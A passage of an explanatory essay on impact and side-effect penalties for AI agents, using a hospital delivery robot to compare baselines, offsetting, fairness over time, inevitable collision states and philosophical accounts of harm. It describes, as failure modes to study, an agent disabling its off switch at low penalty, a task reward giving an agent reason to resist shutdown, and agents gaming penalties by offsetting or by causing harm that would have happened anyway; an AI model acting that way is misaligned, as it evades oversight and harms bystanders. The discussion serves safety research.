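A limit on a sum or an average lets the robot offset a large effect at one moment with smaller effects at others. Suppose the hospital limits the average force over three seconds to 50 N. A push of 150 N for one second followed by two seconds without contact meets this limit, but the pause doesn't make the push hurt less. For waiting, though, a limit on the total fits the harm better than a limit on each wait, because a nurse who loses 10 seconds at one door is about as late as a nurse who loses 2 seconds at each of five doors.

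Harmless activity also dilutes an average. If the robot that crowded a patient for 20 seconds on one of its ten deliveries makes ten more through empty corridors at night, its average falls from 2 seconds per delivery to 1, although the patient was crowded for just as long. A daily total would stay at 20 seconds.

### When one person loses and another gains

Suppose the robot delays a nurse by 10 seconds at a doorway and, by doing so, saves a porter 10 seconds. Let $\Delta_i$ be the number of seconds that person $i$ loses compared with the baseline, with a negative number for a gain. A designer could judge the robot by any of these:

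$$\text{net total: } \sum_i \Delta_i \qquad \text{sum of losses: } \sum_i \max(\Delta_i, 0) \qquad \text{limit per person: } \Delta_i \le c \text{ for every } i$$

With a limit of 5 seconds per person, they give these results:

| What the robot does | Net total | Sum of losses | Limit of 5 s per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the nurse 10 s and saves the porter 10 s | 0 | 10 | Broken |
| Costs 20 people 1 s each | 20 | 20 | Kept |
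| Costs the nurse 10 s at a door and saves her 10 s at the lift | 0 | 0 | Kept |

In the first case, the net total is the same as if nothing had happened. The sum of losses includes the nurse's 10 seconds, because the maximum is taken for each person before adding. The general formula of Krakovna and colleagues also applies its loss function to each source of value before adding the results. If the designer reversed the order and took the maximum of the total, the porter's gain would cancel the nurse's loss again.

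The limit per person also detects the nurse's loss but misses the 20 people who lose a second each. It is only partly a fixed limit, because a delay is measured against a baseline.

In the last case, the loss and the gain fall on the same nurse during the same trip, and she arrives on time. The robot passes all three tests, which seems right.

### Counting other people's prospects

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) studied how an agent could add up the interests of several other people. The agent shares a space, such as a student kitchen, with others who use it afterwards. When the agent finishes in a state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of $\alpha F(s')$, where $\alpha$ is a "caring coefficient" and $F$ summarizes how well the others can expect to do from $s'$.

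This approach measures other people's prospects, whereas relative reachability measures the agent's own. In one test, a tall agent that considered only what it might want to do later put the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter agent who came next needed an extra step. An agent that considered the other's abilities avoided this.

They compared three versions of $F$. In each, $V(s')$ is the total reward that one of the other agents can expect from $s'$, $P(V)$ is the probability that the acting agent assigns to that $V$, and $s_0$ is the starting state. They tested the versions in a gridworld with six agents that all want to play with the same doll and prefer a short walk to it. The first agent has a caring coefficient of 10 and must decide where to leave the doll.

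| Version of $F$ | Formula | Where the agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $\sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$ | As close as possible to most of the others |
| Worst case | $\min_V V(s')$ | Where the farthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Losses only | $\sum_V P(V) \min(V(s'), V(s_0))$ | Where it found it, because moving it would harm agent 6 |

An agent without the extra reward walked off with the doll. The expected value works like the net total, so shorter walks for most agents outweigh a longer walk for one. Counting only losses prevents this, but gives the agent no credit for an arrangement that would help nearly everyone. Using the worst case protects whoever has the poorest prospects. If a nurse were well ahead of schedule, it would let the robot delay her by any amount that still left her better off than the porter.

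Even the version that counts only losses allows some cancelling. In the 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari and colleagues warned that the best strategy might still be to cause harm and then do just enough good to offset it. This can happen because $V$ is a single number for everything that matters to a person. A robot that bruised a nurse and then carried her supplies upstairs could leave $V$ unchanged. If one $V$ covers a whole ward, one person's gain can also offset another's loss.

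The preprint also contains an experiment in which the net total does not determine which of two agents should wait. The agents work at the same time and each has to build a box, but they need the same key. The first agent learns, with a weight on the second agent's reward, while the second follows fixed rules.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
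| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent gives almost no weight to the second, it leaves with the key, and the second can't finish. With a weight above 0.011, it returns the key. It loses 1 point by doing so but saves the second agent 90. With a weight above 1, it waits and lets the second agent have the key first. This shifts 8 points from the first agent to the second and leaves their total at −58, so who goes first depends only on the weights.

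Weights can also shift a burden onto somebody outside the exchange. In another of the 2022 experiments, the owner of a garden loses 20 points whenever somebody walks across it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent walks round the garden. With a weight of 10, each crossing counts as a loss of 200 points, so the agent builds a fence for 50 points to keep others out. A third agent, who has the ordinary weight of 1, then has to walk further.

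$F$ can measure options instead of welfare, meaning the tasks that others are still able to start. In one world the agent has to leave the only key to a mail room in one of three places. Two of the five other agents can get into the nearest place, four into the next, and all five into the farthest. The agent chose the nearest place with a caring coefficient of 1, the middle one with 5, and the farthest with 25. At a coefficient of 5, letting in the fifth agent is worth only 1 point, less than the agent loses by walking farther, so the fifth agent never gets its package. A rule that everybody must be able to reach the key would have required the farthest place at any coefficient. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) likewise defines the side effects of a plan by what other agents can still do.

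In all these sums, one person's points count as much as another's. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that agents' rewards may be on very different scales and that coefficients to correct for this may be hard to choose. Even when effects are all measured in seconds, 10 seconds probably matter more to a nurse answering an alarm than to a porter returning an empty bed.

A compromise between the net total and the worst case is to count gains but give them less weight. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests the generalized Gini function, which gives more weight to people with poorer prospects. Suppose the nurse and the porter start out equal and the worse-off person has a weight of 2. The nurse's 10 lost seconds then count as 20 and the porter's 10 saved seconds as 10. The robot would have to save the porter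 20 seconds to break even.

### Taking turns

If the robot holds up one nurse today and another tomorrow, the delays may balance out over time. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) shows that whether they balance depends on when somebody checks. In its example, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccines over four months. One plan serves country A for two months and then country B, while the other sends both 10,000 a month. The totals are equal at the end, but under the first plan B receives nothing for the first two months.

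The same method applies to waiting. Suppose the robot makes four trips and delays either nurse A or nurse B by 10 seconds on each trip.

| | Order A, B, B, A | Order A, A, B, B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in total waiting at the end | 0 s | 0 s |
| Largest difference after any trip | 10 s | 20 s |
| A's total minus the average, added up over the four trips | 5 + 0 − 5 + 0 = 0 | 5 + 10 + 5 + 0 = 20 |

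Both orders are fair when checked at the end, but the second is worse when judged by its worst moment. In the last row, each person has a running account, so a period in which A is behind can cancel one in which she is ahead. This requires the robot to remember who has waited, which a fixed limit on the present state doesn't. Alamdari and colleagues point out that a single fairness score per moment can't easily allow for such cancelling, because it doesn't record who was ahead. Their examples are vaccines, doughnuts and loans, and the reasoning applies fairly well to waiting. It doesn't apply to painful contact, since a patient with a bruise is no better off when the next patient gets one too.

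### Which cancelling each test gets wrong

| Test | Cancelling it wrongly permits | Cancelling it wrongly forbids or ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | Undoing the result of the task, as with the vase | Little, since wanted repair also lowers the penalty |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | Little, since undoing an effect earns nothing back | Repair that people want, such as closing a door |
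| Limit on each moment | None | A longer wait at one door that saves the same nurse time at the next |
| Limit on a sum or average | A painful push in exchange for gentle contact later | Little, if the harm really adds up over time |
| Net total over people | Harm to one person in exchange for a gain to another | Little |
| Sum of each person's losses | A bruise in exchange for saved time, if one number covers both | A short delay to one person that saves many others time |
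| Limit for each person | Shifting delay from one person onto many, if each stays under the limit | Holding up a nurse for 6 seconds to let a resuscitation team through |

Letting a gain cancel a loss is easiest to defend when both affect the same person and are of the same kind, as with a nurse's time at the door and at the lift. A test can reasonably subtract the seconds she loses from the seconds she gains over a trip. When the gain goes to somebody else, calculating a net total doesn't establish that the nurse ought to accept the loss, and a hospital that uses one has already decided that she should.

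## What about effects that arrive late or build up?

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue against the stepwise inaction baseline with the example of an agent that drops a vase from the roof of a tall building. One step later, the vase is in the air and still whole, so the actual world differs from the baseline only in where the vase is. By the time the vase hits the pavement, the baseline starts from a world in which the vase was already falling, and doing nothing for one step wouldn't have saved it. The vase breaks in both worlds, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

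A measure of reachability might still detect the drop, because the agent can't catch the vase and can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Harm that the agent could still prevent is harder to detect. If the agent puts the vase on a conveyor belt, it can take the vase off a step later, so it can still reach almost all the states it could reach before.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives a case with an off switch. The agent's only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. If it disables the switch at step 1, it can collect $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 with the paper's discount factor of 0.996. If it does nothing at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step 2, so the formula gives doing nothing a value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$,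 or 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, 1. Continuing to do nothing would lead to shutdown, and a comparison with that outcome would have made the penalty 250. The version of the paper's method without a predictive model failed this test.

### Inaction rollouts

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. Krakovna and colleagues use rollouts in their 2018 work as follows:

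1. Take the actual state $s_t$ and the baseline state $s'_t$, which a no-op in place of the last action would have produced.
2. From each of them, predict the states that follow if the agent takes only no-ops.
3. Give each predicted state a value, weight later states less, and add up each series.
4. Base the penalty on the difference between the two sums.

For one source of value $V$, the sum is

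$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V(s_k),$$

where $s_k$ is the state $k$ steps into the rollout from $s$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1.

Let $V$ be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken, and suppose it breaks three steps into the rollout. In the rollout from the baseline, the vase stays whole, so the sum is 1. In the rollout from the actual state, only the first three terms are nonzero, and they add up to $1-\gamma^3$. The difference is $\gamma^3$, or 0.97 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The agent receives this penalty when it lets go of the vase.

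Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts only at step 9. This is easier to compute, but if the vase were on a long belt and broke at step 12, it would still be whole in both rollouts at step 9. A single comparison can also miss a harm that ended before step 9, such as a patient's pain from step 3 to step 6.

Adding up all the steps avoids both problems, but the discount factor gives late harms less weight. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a vase that breaks after 100 steps counts 0.37 times as much as one that breaks immediately. If a step lasts a minute, a harm that arrives a day later counts about half a millionth as much as an immediate one, so the robot could practically ignore it.

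A designer can raise $\gamma$ to give later harms more weight, but it isn't clear where to stop. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) describe a similar problem for people in *The Paralysis Argument*. They argue that, given plausible assumptions about the long-run effects of everyday actions, ordinary moral constraints on doing harm imply that people should do as little as possible. A robot that counted every distant effect of its deliveries at full weight might likewise do best to stay in its dock. The response they find most promising is for people to accept a demanding duty to do good in the long term, but this is little help in designing a delivery robot.

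Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing further. An agent considering a jump can't plan its landing, because in the rollout it takes no action after leaving the ground. They suggest predicting with a different policy, such as the one the agent is following. The penalty would then reflect only the effects of a jump with a proper landing.

### The red light and the open door

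Rollouts also miss some late effects. In an example Krakovna gave in 2020, a car has to drive from A to B along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, it keeps its speed by default, so it moves forward even during a no-op. There is a red light on the way, with a pedestrian on the crossing.

Suppose reaching B earns 100 points, stopping at the light loses 2 points for the delay, and hitting the pedestrian carries a penalty of $P$. We ignore any penalty for the car's change of position.

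At A, the rollouts compare accelerating and then doing nothing with staying put. The car hits the pedestrian only in the first, so it receives the penalty $P$ as soon as it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. When it gets to the crossing, doing nothing already means a collision, so driving on matches the baseline and adds no penalty. If the measure counts all changes, braking adds another $P$, because the pedestrian would have been hit by default.

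With the inaction baseline, the car is still at A and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the car pays only if it hits somebody. These are the totals for each plan, charging a collision once for simplicity:

| Baseline and measure | $P$ | Stay at A | Stop at the light | Drive through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, losses only | 50 | 0 | 48 | 50 |
| Stepwise, losses only | 150 | 0 | −52 | −50 |
| Stepwise, all changes | 50 | 0 | −2 | 50 |
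| Inaction | 50 | 0 | 98 | 50 |
| Inaction | 150 | 0 | 98 | −50 |

With the stepwise baseline, the car doesn't stop at the light for any value of $P$. It runs the pedestrian over if $P$ is below 100 and never sets off if $P$ is above 100. With the inaction baseline, it stops at the light whenever $P$ is more than 2.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem in their 2018 work. On a winding road, a no-op always leads to a crash, so a car judged against the stepwise baseline isn't penalized for spilling coffee over its seats. They suggest replacing the no-op with a better default, such as following the road, but find it hard to define one that suits every task.

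The 2020 paper's corresponding example is an open door. An agent must open the door of a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so closing the door takes an extra step without reducing the penalty. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world where the agent stayed in the house and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

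### The trade-off, and two ways round it

Closing the door is offsetting, and so is putting the rescued vase back on the belt, as agents with the inaction baseline did in the Vase experiment. The stepwise baseline removes the reason for both, while the inaction baseline allows both. Choosing between them therefore means giving up either some control over delayed effects or some protection against harmful offsetting. The starting-state baseline avoids this trade-off, but it leads agents to interfere with changes that other people make.

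Krakovna and colleagues (2020) decide whether the agent should undo an effect by asking whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, so it should undo the effects of opening it. It takes the vase off the belt to keep it whole, so it should not then break the vase. They recommend the inaction baseline, with a task reward that covers effects that are part of the task.

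In practice, the designer rewards the agent in every state where the task is still done, which gives it a reason not to undo the task as long as the reward per step exceeds the penalty per step. Suppose again that 18 steps are left after the rescue and the penalty is 2 points per step. If the agent earns 5 points for every step that the vase is off the belt, instead of 50 points for lifting it, it gains another 54 points after the penalty by leaving the vase off the belt. It loses most of those points if it puts the vase back.

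Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, because their reward arrives gradually. And an agent rewarded for as long as the task stays done has a new reason to resist shutdown. They propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching the goal and could undo everything else. This requires a reliable graph, and they leave open how to extend the approach to tasks without a goal state.

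Krakovna's other remedy is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. After the rescue, the baseline becomes a world in which the vase is safe and the agent does nothing more, so putting the vase back in danger counts as a deviation. The designer still has to compare rollouts at each restart, or an open door would become part of the new baseline without being penalized. The method suits a robot that receives its reward once, at the bedside. If the robot also gets a small reward for every metre of progress, the baseline restarts at nearly every step and becomes the stepwise baseline again.

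The method that Krakovna and colleagues tested in 2020 rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks. In a world without chance, a task counts for

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from the actual state and $n'$ the number from the inaction baseline. Suppose the task is to put flowers in the vase, which takes 8 steps from the shop and 5 from the house. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 it counts for 0.92 if the agent closed the door and for 0 if the vase has broken. If the vase would have broken anyway, $n'$ is infinite and the task counts for 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by interfering.

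In small gridworlds, the exact version caused no side effects and no interference, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. On that puzzle, a neural network that approximated it averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. None of the test worlds contained anything like the open door, so only the argument supports using the inaction baseline for delayed effects.

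### An agent that ties its own hands

Stuart Armstrong, who with Levinstein introduced the baseline in which the AI is never turned on, has argued that all three baselines can make an agent inconsistent over time. Such an agent has a reason to restrict what it can do later, even if it gives up some reward by doing so. His example is a robot on a grid that earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red button, which earns it no reward.

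The robot starts seven squares from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes three squares from the red one, so the robot pays twice, once as the red button comes within easier reach and once as it recedes. A detour of 46 steps keeps well away from it. The robot can also block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for the next 40 turns. With $\gamma$ at 0.8, a reward of 2 for the blue button and a value of 1 for the red one, Armstrong's formulas give these totals:

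| Plan | Discounted reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 0.336 | 0.605 | −0.269 |
| Detour | 0.000 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| Block itself, then direct route | 0.336 | 0.210 | 0.126 |

The robot does better than staying put only if it blocks itself, even though it was never going to move south. It gives up an option that affected only its penalty. The size of the problem depends on the numbers, though. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the penalty is 0.283 for blocking and only 0.076 for the direct route, so the robot would walk past without blocking itself.

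If the description of the world records whether the robot has blocked itself, the same state always earns the same reward and the inconsistency disappears. But the robot still has the same reason to block itself. Sometimes this is welcome. For example, if the car at A could set a timer that brakes at the red light, accelerating and then doing nothing would no longer lead to a collision. The car would avoid the penalty $P$ and earn 98 points for stopping.

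### When a fixed limit registers the harm

A fixed limit at the crossing avoids all this because it doesn't depend on what would have happened by default. Suppose the car must always be able to stop before reaching a person. At 14 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 7 m/s every second, it needs 14 m to stop. If it is 10 m from the pedestrian and still moving at 14 m/s, it violates the limit, even if it is only coasting.

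The same limit doesn't help with a box left on a staircase. The hospital robot puts the box down at 10:00, and a nurse trips over it at 10:20. By then the robot is 40 m away and has never touched her, so it has stayed within every limit on distance, speed and force. The hospital could forbid leaving objects on stairs, but only if somebody thought of that hazard beforehand. An inaction rollout could register the box when the robot puts it down, if the prediction includes people using the stairs and $\gamma$ is high enough for effects 20 minutes later to count.

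Robotics has a partial answer, which is to apply the limit before the harm has become unavoidable. In *Inevitable collision states*, an early statement of the idea from 2004, Fraichard and Asama defined a set of states that a robot should never enter. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, puts the definition as follows:

$$s \text{ is an inevitable collision state if, for every control sequence } \varphi, \text{ there is a time } t \text{ at which } \varphi(s,t) \text{ is a collision.}$$

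Here $\varphi(s,t)$ is the state the robot reaches at time $t$ if it starts from $s$ and follows $\varphi$. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle that is 2 m from a wall and moving at 100 km/h. It hasn't hit anything yet, but nothing it can do will prevent a crash. At low speeds these states are nearly the same as the collision states, but the region they form grows dramatically with speed.

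This is still a fixed limit, since a state is either in the forbidden set or not, and the test needs no baseline. Like an inaction rollout, the test requires a prediction, but it must consider everything the robot could do, not only what happens if it does nothing.

For a robot that approaches a stationary object at speed $v$ and can brake at $a$, Fraichard gives the critical distance as $v^2/2a$. If the object comes towards the robot at speed $v_b$, it becomes

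$$\frac{(v+v_b)^2}{2a},$$

because the robot must not only stop but also reverse until it is retreating as fast as the object approaches. A robot that moves at 1.0 m/s and can stop in 0.3 s needs 0.15 m for a wall. For a nurse walking towards it at 1.6 m/s it needs 1.01 m, a free path behind it, and the ability to reverse at 1.6 m/s.

Fraichard also requires the robot to look ahead without a time limit. If the nurse is 1.0 m away, the robot is already just inside the forbidden region, but it can delay the collision for about 0.7 s by braking and reversing. A robot that looked only half a second ahead would classify its position as safe.

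### What the robot has to assume about people

To know whether a collision is inevitable, a robot has to know how everything around it will move, which is easy for a wall because it stays still. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, calculate the forbidden states with reachability analysis, which works out whole sets of reachable states instead of testing sample movements one by one. Their algorithm is for static environments.

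The robot can assume a top speed for people and treat everywhere they could reach as occupied. Somebody who can walk at 1.6 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 0.64 m after 0.4 s, and within 8 m after 5 s. A robot that had to stay out of that whole area could hardly enter a busy corridor. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues note in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that the set of inevitable collision states in a crowd is often so large that the robot has to stop and wait too much. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and let the robot accept a certain level of risk. Their model also accounts for people reacting to the robot.

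Other work weakens the guarantee. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* concludes that permanent safety can't generally be ensured among moving objects, though it achieves this in two special cases. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) requires only passive safety, meaning that the robot comes to a full stop before any collision. Passive safety is more robust when pedestrians don't move as the robot predicted, but someone can still walk into the stationary robot.

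Whether a robot avoids collisions can also depend on what the people around it do. Fraichard examined the collision avoidance of several museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair, and found that all either treated moving people as stationary or looked ahead for only a limited time. They had still run in crowds without notable collisions. He conjectured that people had avoided the robots, and that the robots might have hit somebody if the people had been blind.

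Recent results with a short prediction fit this picture. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a safety shield predicts a few steps ahead and vetoes a forward move that would lead to contact. The tests covered 1,839 episodes for each of two navigation policies:

| Share of episodes ending in a collision | First policy, no shield | First policy, shield | Second policy, no shield | Second policy, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
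| The robot walked into somebody | 13.1% | 2.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Somebody's path crossed the robot's from the side or rear | 24.7% | 16.2% | 18.7% | 4.4% |

The shield removed 82% and 93% of the collisions in the first row, but only 35% and 76% of those in the second. People who come from the side leave the robot less time, and their movements affect the outcome more.

None of these methods covers the box on the stairs, because they count only collisions with the robot itself. In principle an engineer could add "somebody trips over something the robot left" to the forbidden outcomes. But putting the box down would not break the limit, because the harm would not be inevitable while the robot could still drive back and remove the box in time. The robot would break the limit only once it was too far away to return before the next person used the stairs, and it would need to know when that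 person was coming.

### Small effects that add up

Some harms consist of many effects that are each too small to matter. Suppose the hospital robot brushes against a parked wheelchair each time it passes and pushes it 1 cm along the wall. After sixty passes the wheelchair has moved 60 cm and blocks a fire door. Here is how different tests judge this, compared with a single push of 60 cm:

| Test | One push of 60 cm | Sixty pushes of 1 cm |
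|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5 cm per push | Broken | Kept |
| Stepwise baseline, penalty equal to the distance | 60 | 60 |
| Stepwise baseline, penalty equal to the distance squared | 3,600 | 60 |
| Inaction baseline, distance squared, measured at the end | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Limit of 20 cm in total per day | Broken | Broken at the 21st push |

Under the stepwise baseline, the penalties can still reflect the total change. If the penalty is proportional to distance, sixty small penalties add up to one large one. If it grows faster than distance, each small penalty is close to zero, and a robot that had to move the wheelchair would receive a lower total penalty by moving it a centimetre at a time. If the penalty measures lost options instead, the first fifty-nine pushes might close off none, and the robot would receive the whole penalty for the push that finally blocks the door.

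The inaction baseline compares the wheelchair's position with where it would have been if the robot had done nothing, so the number of pushes doesn't matter. It also gives the robot a reason to push the wheelchair back, which is the kind of offsetting a hospital would want. But the result depends heavily on when the comparison starts. If the robot begins a new episode every morning, yesterday's 60 cm becomes part of today's baseline, and the wheelchair can move down the corridor over a week without any one day's total looking serious.

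The fixed limit that suits such harms is a dose limit, a bound on the total over a period, like those that safety rules set for noise and radiation. Many harms also fade, so a useful version lets the total shrink between exposures:

$$D_t = \rho\, D_{t-1} + c_t \le C$$

Here $c_t$ is the new exposure, $D_t$ is the running total, $C$ is the limit, and $\rho$ is the share of the earlier total that remains when the next exposure comes. Suppose the robot disturbs a patient once an hour, each disturbance counts as 1, and $C$ is 5. If half the effect wears off each hour, the total never rises above 2, so the robot can continue indefinitely. If only a tenth wears off each hour, the seventh disturbance breaks the limit, and if nothing wears off, the sixth does.

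To use this limit, the hospital has to know $\rho$ and $C$, and good figures for frail patients may not exist. The inaction baseline needs neither number, but it requires predicting how the patient would have slept without the robot's visits, and that prediction becomes less reliable with every hour. Besides $\rho$ and $C$, the dose limit needs only a log of the visits. The hospital should keep one log per patient, covering all the robots, because five robots that each stay at a dose of 4 would together give the patient a dose of 20.

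## What if the bystander would have been harmed anyway?

A comparison with inaction excludes every change that would have happened without the agent. This works well in the Sushi environment of Krakovna and colleagues, where the person would have eaten the dish anyway. But it also excludes changes that the agent caused, if they would have happened without it.

### Three cases with the same bruise

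Suppose that a linen trolley breaks loose on a ramp in the hospital basement and rolls towards a nurse. It will hit her hip with a force of 120 N and leave a bruise. The hospital limits the contact force of its robots to 100 N. Consider three cases:

- **Failure to prevent.** The robot is parked beside the ramp. It could roll forward and block the trolley, but it stays where it is, and the trolley hits her.
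- **Pre-emption.** The robot drives into her with 120 N and knocks her out of the trolley's path, just before the trolley would have hit her in the same place.
- **Double blow.** There is no trolley. Two robots drive into her at the same instant with 120 N each. Either blow alone would have caused the bruise, and we assume that it is no worse for there being two.

| Case | If the robot had done nothing | Harm compared with inaction | Limit of 100 N |
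|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent | Same bruise, from the trolley | None | Kept |
| Pre-emption | Same bruise, from the trolley | None | Broken |
| Double blow | Same bruise, from the other robot | None for either robot | Broken by both |

Under the counterfactual comparison, none of the three cases counts as harm. Most people would probably accept this for the parked robot, even if they wished it had helped. They would object in the other two cases, because a robot bruised the nurse. Both of those cases also break the fixed limit. The double blow is a particular problem for the comparison, because the harms of the two robots add up to zero even though nothing else touched her.

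Pre-emption and the double blow are both overdetermined harms, meaning that another cause would have produced them if the robot had not. A penalty that ignores such harms gives the robot a reason to cause them. Suppose driving into the nurse gets the robot to the lift 5 seconds sooner, each second is worth 1 point, and the penalty for causing a bruise is 100 points. If the robot estimates the chance that the trolley will hit her at $p$, its expected penalty is $100(1-p)$. It then drives into her whenever $p$ is above 0.95, so the penalty protects people least when they are already in the most danger.

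The result also depends on timing. Under the rollout formula that adds up the value of each predicted step, an agent that breaks a vase gets a penalty of 1 if the vase would otherwise have stayed whole. If the vase would have fallen off a belt three steps later, the penalty is $1-\gamma^3$, or about 0.03 with $\gamma$ at 0.99, because it covers only the three steps in which the vase would still have been whole. That seems reasonable for a vase nobody could have saved, but it is much harder to tell the nurse that the robot's blow matters only for the time before the trolley would have hit.

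The double blow has a fairly simple remedy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed two people who shoot a man at the same moment, each with a shot that would have killed him on its own. Neither shooter alone makes him worse off, but together they do, and Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm somebody. A hospital can apply this idea by using a baseline in which all its robots do nothing. The nurse is unhurt in that baseline, so the fleet receives the full penalty, though somebody still has to decide how to divide it. This doesn't help with pre-emption, because the trolley isn't one of the robots and would still have hit her.

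### When the limit forbids a rescue

Other cases count against the fixed limit. Suppose a forklift is reversing towards a nurse who has her back to it. A robot beside her can grip her arm and pull her to safety, but it must move her half a metre in 0.6 seconds. If she weighs 65 kg, and we ignore friction and any steps she takes herself, this requires a force of about 180 N. At the permitted 100 N, the robot would move her only 28 cm in that time, which would leave her leg in the forklift's path.

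Comparing the pull with inaction gives the right answer here, because a bruised arm is far better than a crushed leg. A robot that treats the force limit as a hard constraint would stand still. The hospital could add an exception that permits 200 N to prevent a worse injury, but whether it applies depends on what would have happened without the pull, so the exception is itself a counterfactual test.

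The limit may still be justified if the robot predicts badly. Suppose that nine in ten of the collisions it foresees would never have happened. Under the exception, it would drag ten people by the arm for every leg it saved. That may be acceptable, but the hospital can't judge without knowing the rate of false alarms, which it probably doesn't know for a new robot.

A crowd can also make a robot exceed the limit. Suppose a fire alarm sounds and people surging down a corridor press a man against a parked robot with a force of 150 N. This is over the limit, although the robot did nothing. Comparing the robot's behaviour with inaction attributes no harm to it, because the two are the same.

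With the absent-robot baseline, the answer depends on what was behind the robot. If there was a wall, the crowd would have pressed the bystander against it just as hard. If there was an empty alcove, he would have had somewhere to go, so the injury counts as a harm from the robot's presence, even though the force reading is the same in both cases.

### Comparative and threshold accounts

Philosophers disagree about harm along similar lines. On a comparative account, an event harms somebody if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Cases of pre-emption are a standard objection to this account. On a non-comparative account, an event harms somebody if it puts them in a bad condition, whatever the alternative was. A threshold account is a non-comparative account that specifies how bad the condition has to be.

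Seana Shiffrin defended a non-comparative account of harm in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). In her example, a rich man drops gold bars from an aeroplane as gifts for the people of an island, and one bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold and is better off overall, but Shiffrin holds that the gift has still harmed him.

She also says that harming somebody to save them from a greater harm can be permissible without their consent, but that harming them merely to benefit them is much harder to justify. In the forklift case, the robot does harm the nurse when it bruises her arm, but this is justified because it saves her from a worse injury. If it dragged her by the arm to get her to a meeting early, she would have a complaint even if she was glad to be early.

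Lukas Meyer argued for a threshold in *Past and Future* (2003), partly to explain how people today can harm future people who would not otherwise exist. On his view, an action harms somebody if it makes their quality of life fall below a set level. The nurse's bruise can then count as a harm from the robot even though the trolley was coming. The weakness is that somebody far above the level can lose a great deal without counting as harmed. Meyer has therefore also supported using the threshold alongside a comparative notion of harm.

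The fixed limit of 100 N applies to the robot's contact with the nurse, while Meyer's threshold for harm applies to the condition she ends up in. That condition is the same whether the robot or the trolley hit her, so a threshold account also needs a way to tell which of them caused it. Comparing her condition with what would have happened otherwise is not enough on its own.

### When doing nothing means a crash

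Doing nothing is a sensible baseline in the forklift case, because the robot might have stood still. It is a much stranger baseline for the car on the winding road, which is not penalized for spilling coffee over its seats.

The car is steering, so nothing except the coffee was about to ruin its seats. The harm looks overdetermined only because the inaction rollouts end with a wrecked car whether or not the coffee spills, and coffee makes no difference to the seats of a wreck. That crash is only predicted, whereas the trolley in the basement really was about to hit the nurse.

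One reply is that the outcome should be compared with what would have happened if the trip had never begun. The car would be in the garage with clean seats, so the spill counts in full. This is the inaction baseline, which has the problems with offsetting described earlier and also needs a starting point. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over a car that a person is already driving. If the agent did nothing from that moment, the car would crash. A hospital robot that runs day and night has no obvious starting point either.

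Comparing a journey with staying at home also counts too many things as harm. If all the other cars had stayed in their garages, each driver would have had an empty road. By this standard, every car harms the drivers behind it just by being on the road, and a robot harms a nurse whenever it takes up space in a corridor. People who share a road or a corridor normally accept that others will sometimes be in their way.

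*Low impact agency* generalizes the problem to any task in which a sudden interruption is harmful. It also describes a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for the next few steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. This would let an agent plan both a jump and its landing. The compromise doesn't help in the coffee example, because the car's plan is still compared with a crash. The plan should instead be compared with an alternative in which the car keeps driving and the coffee stays in the cup.

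### Harm compared with a default action

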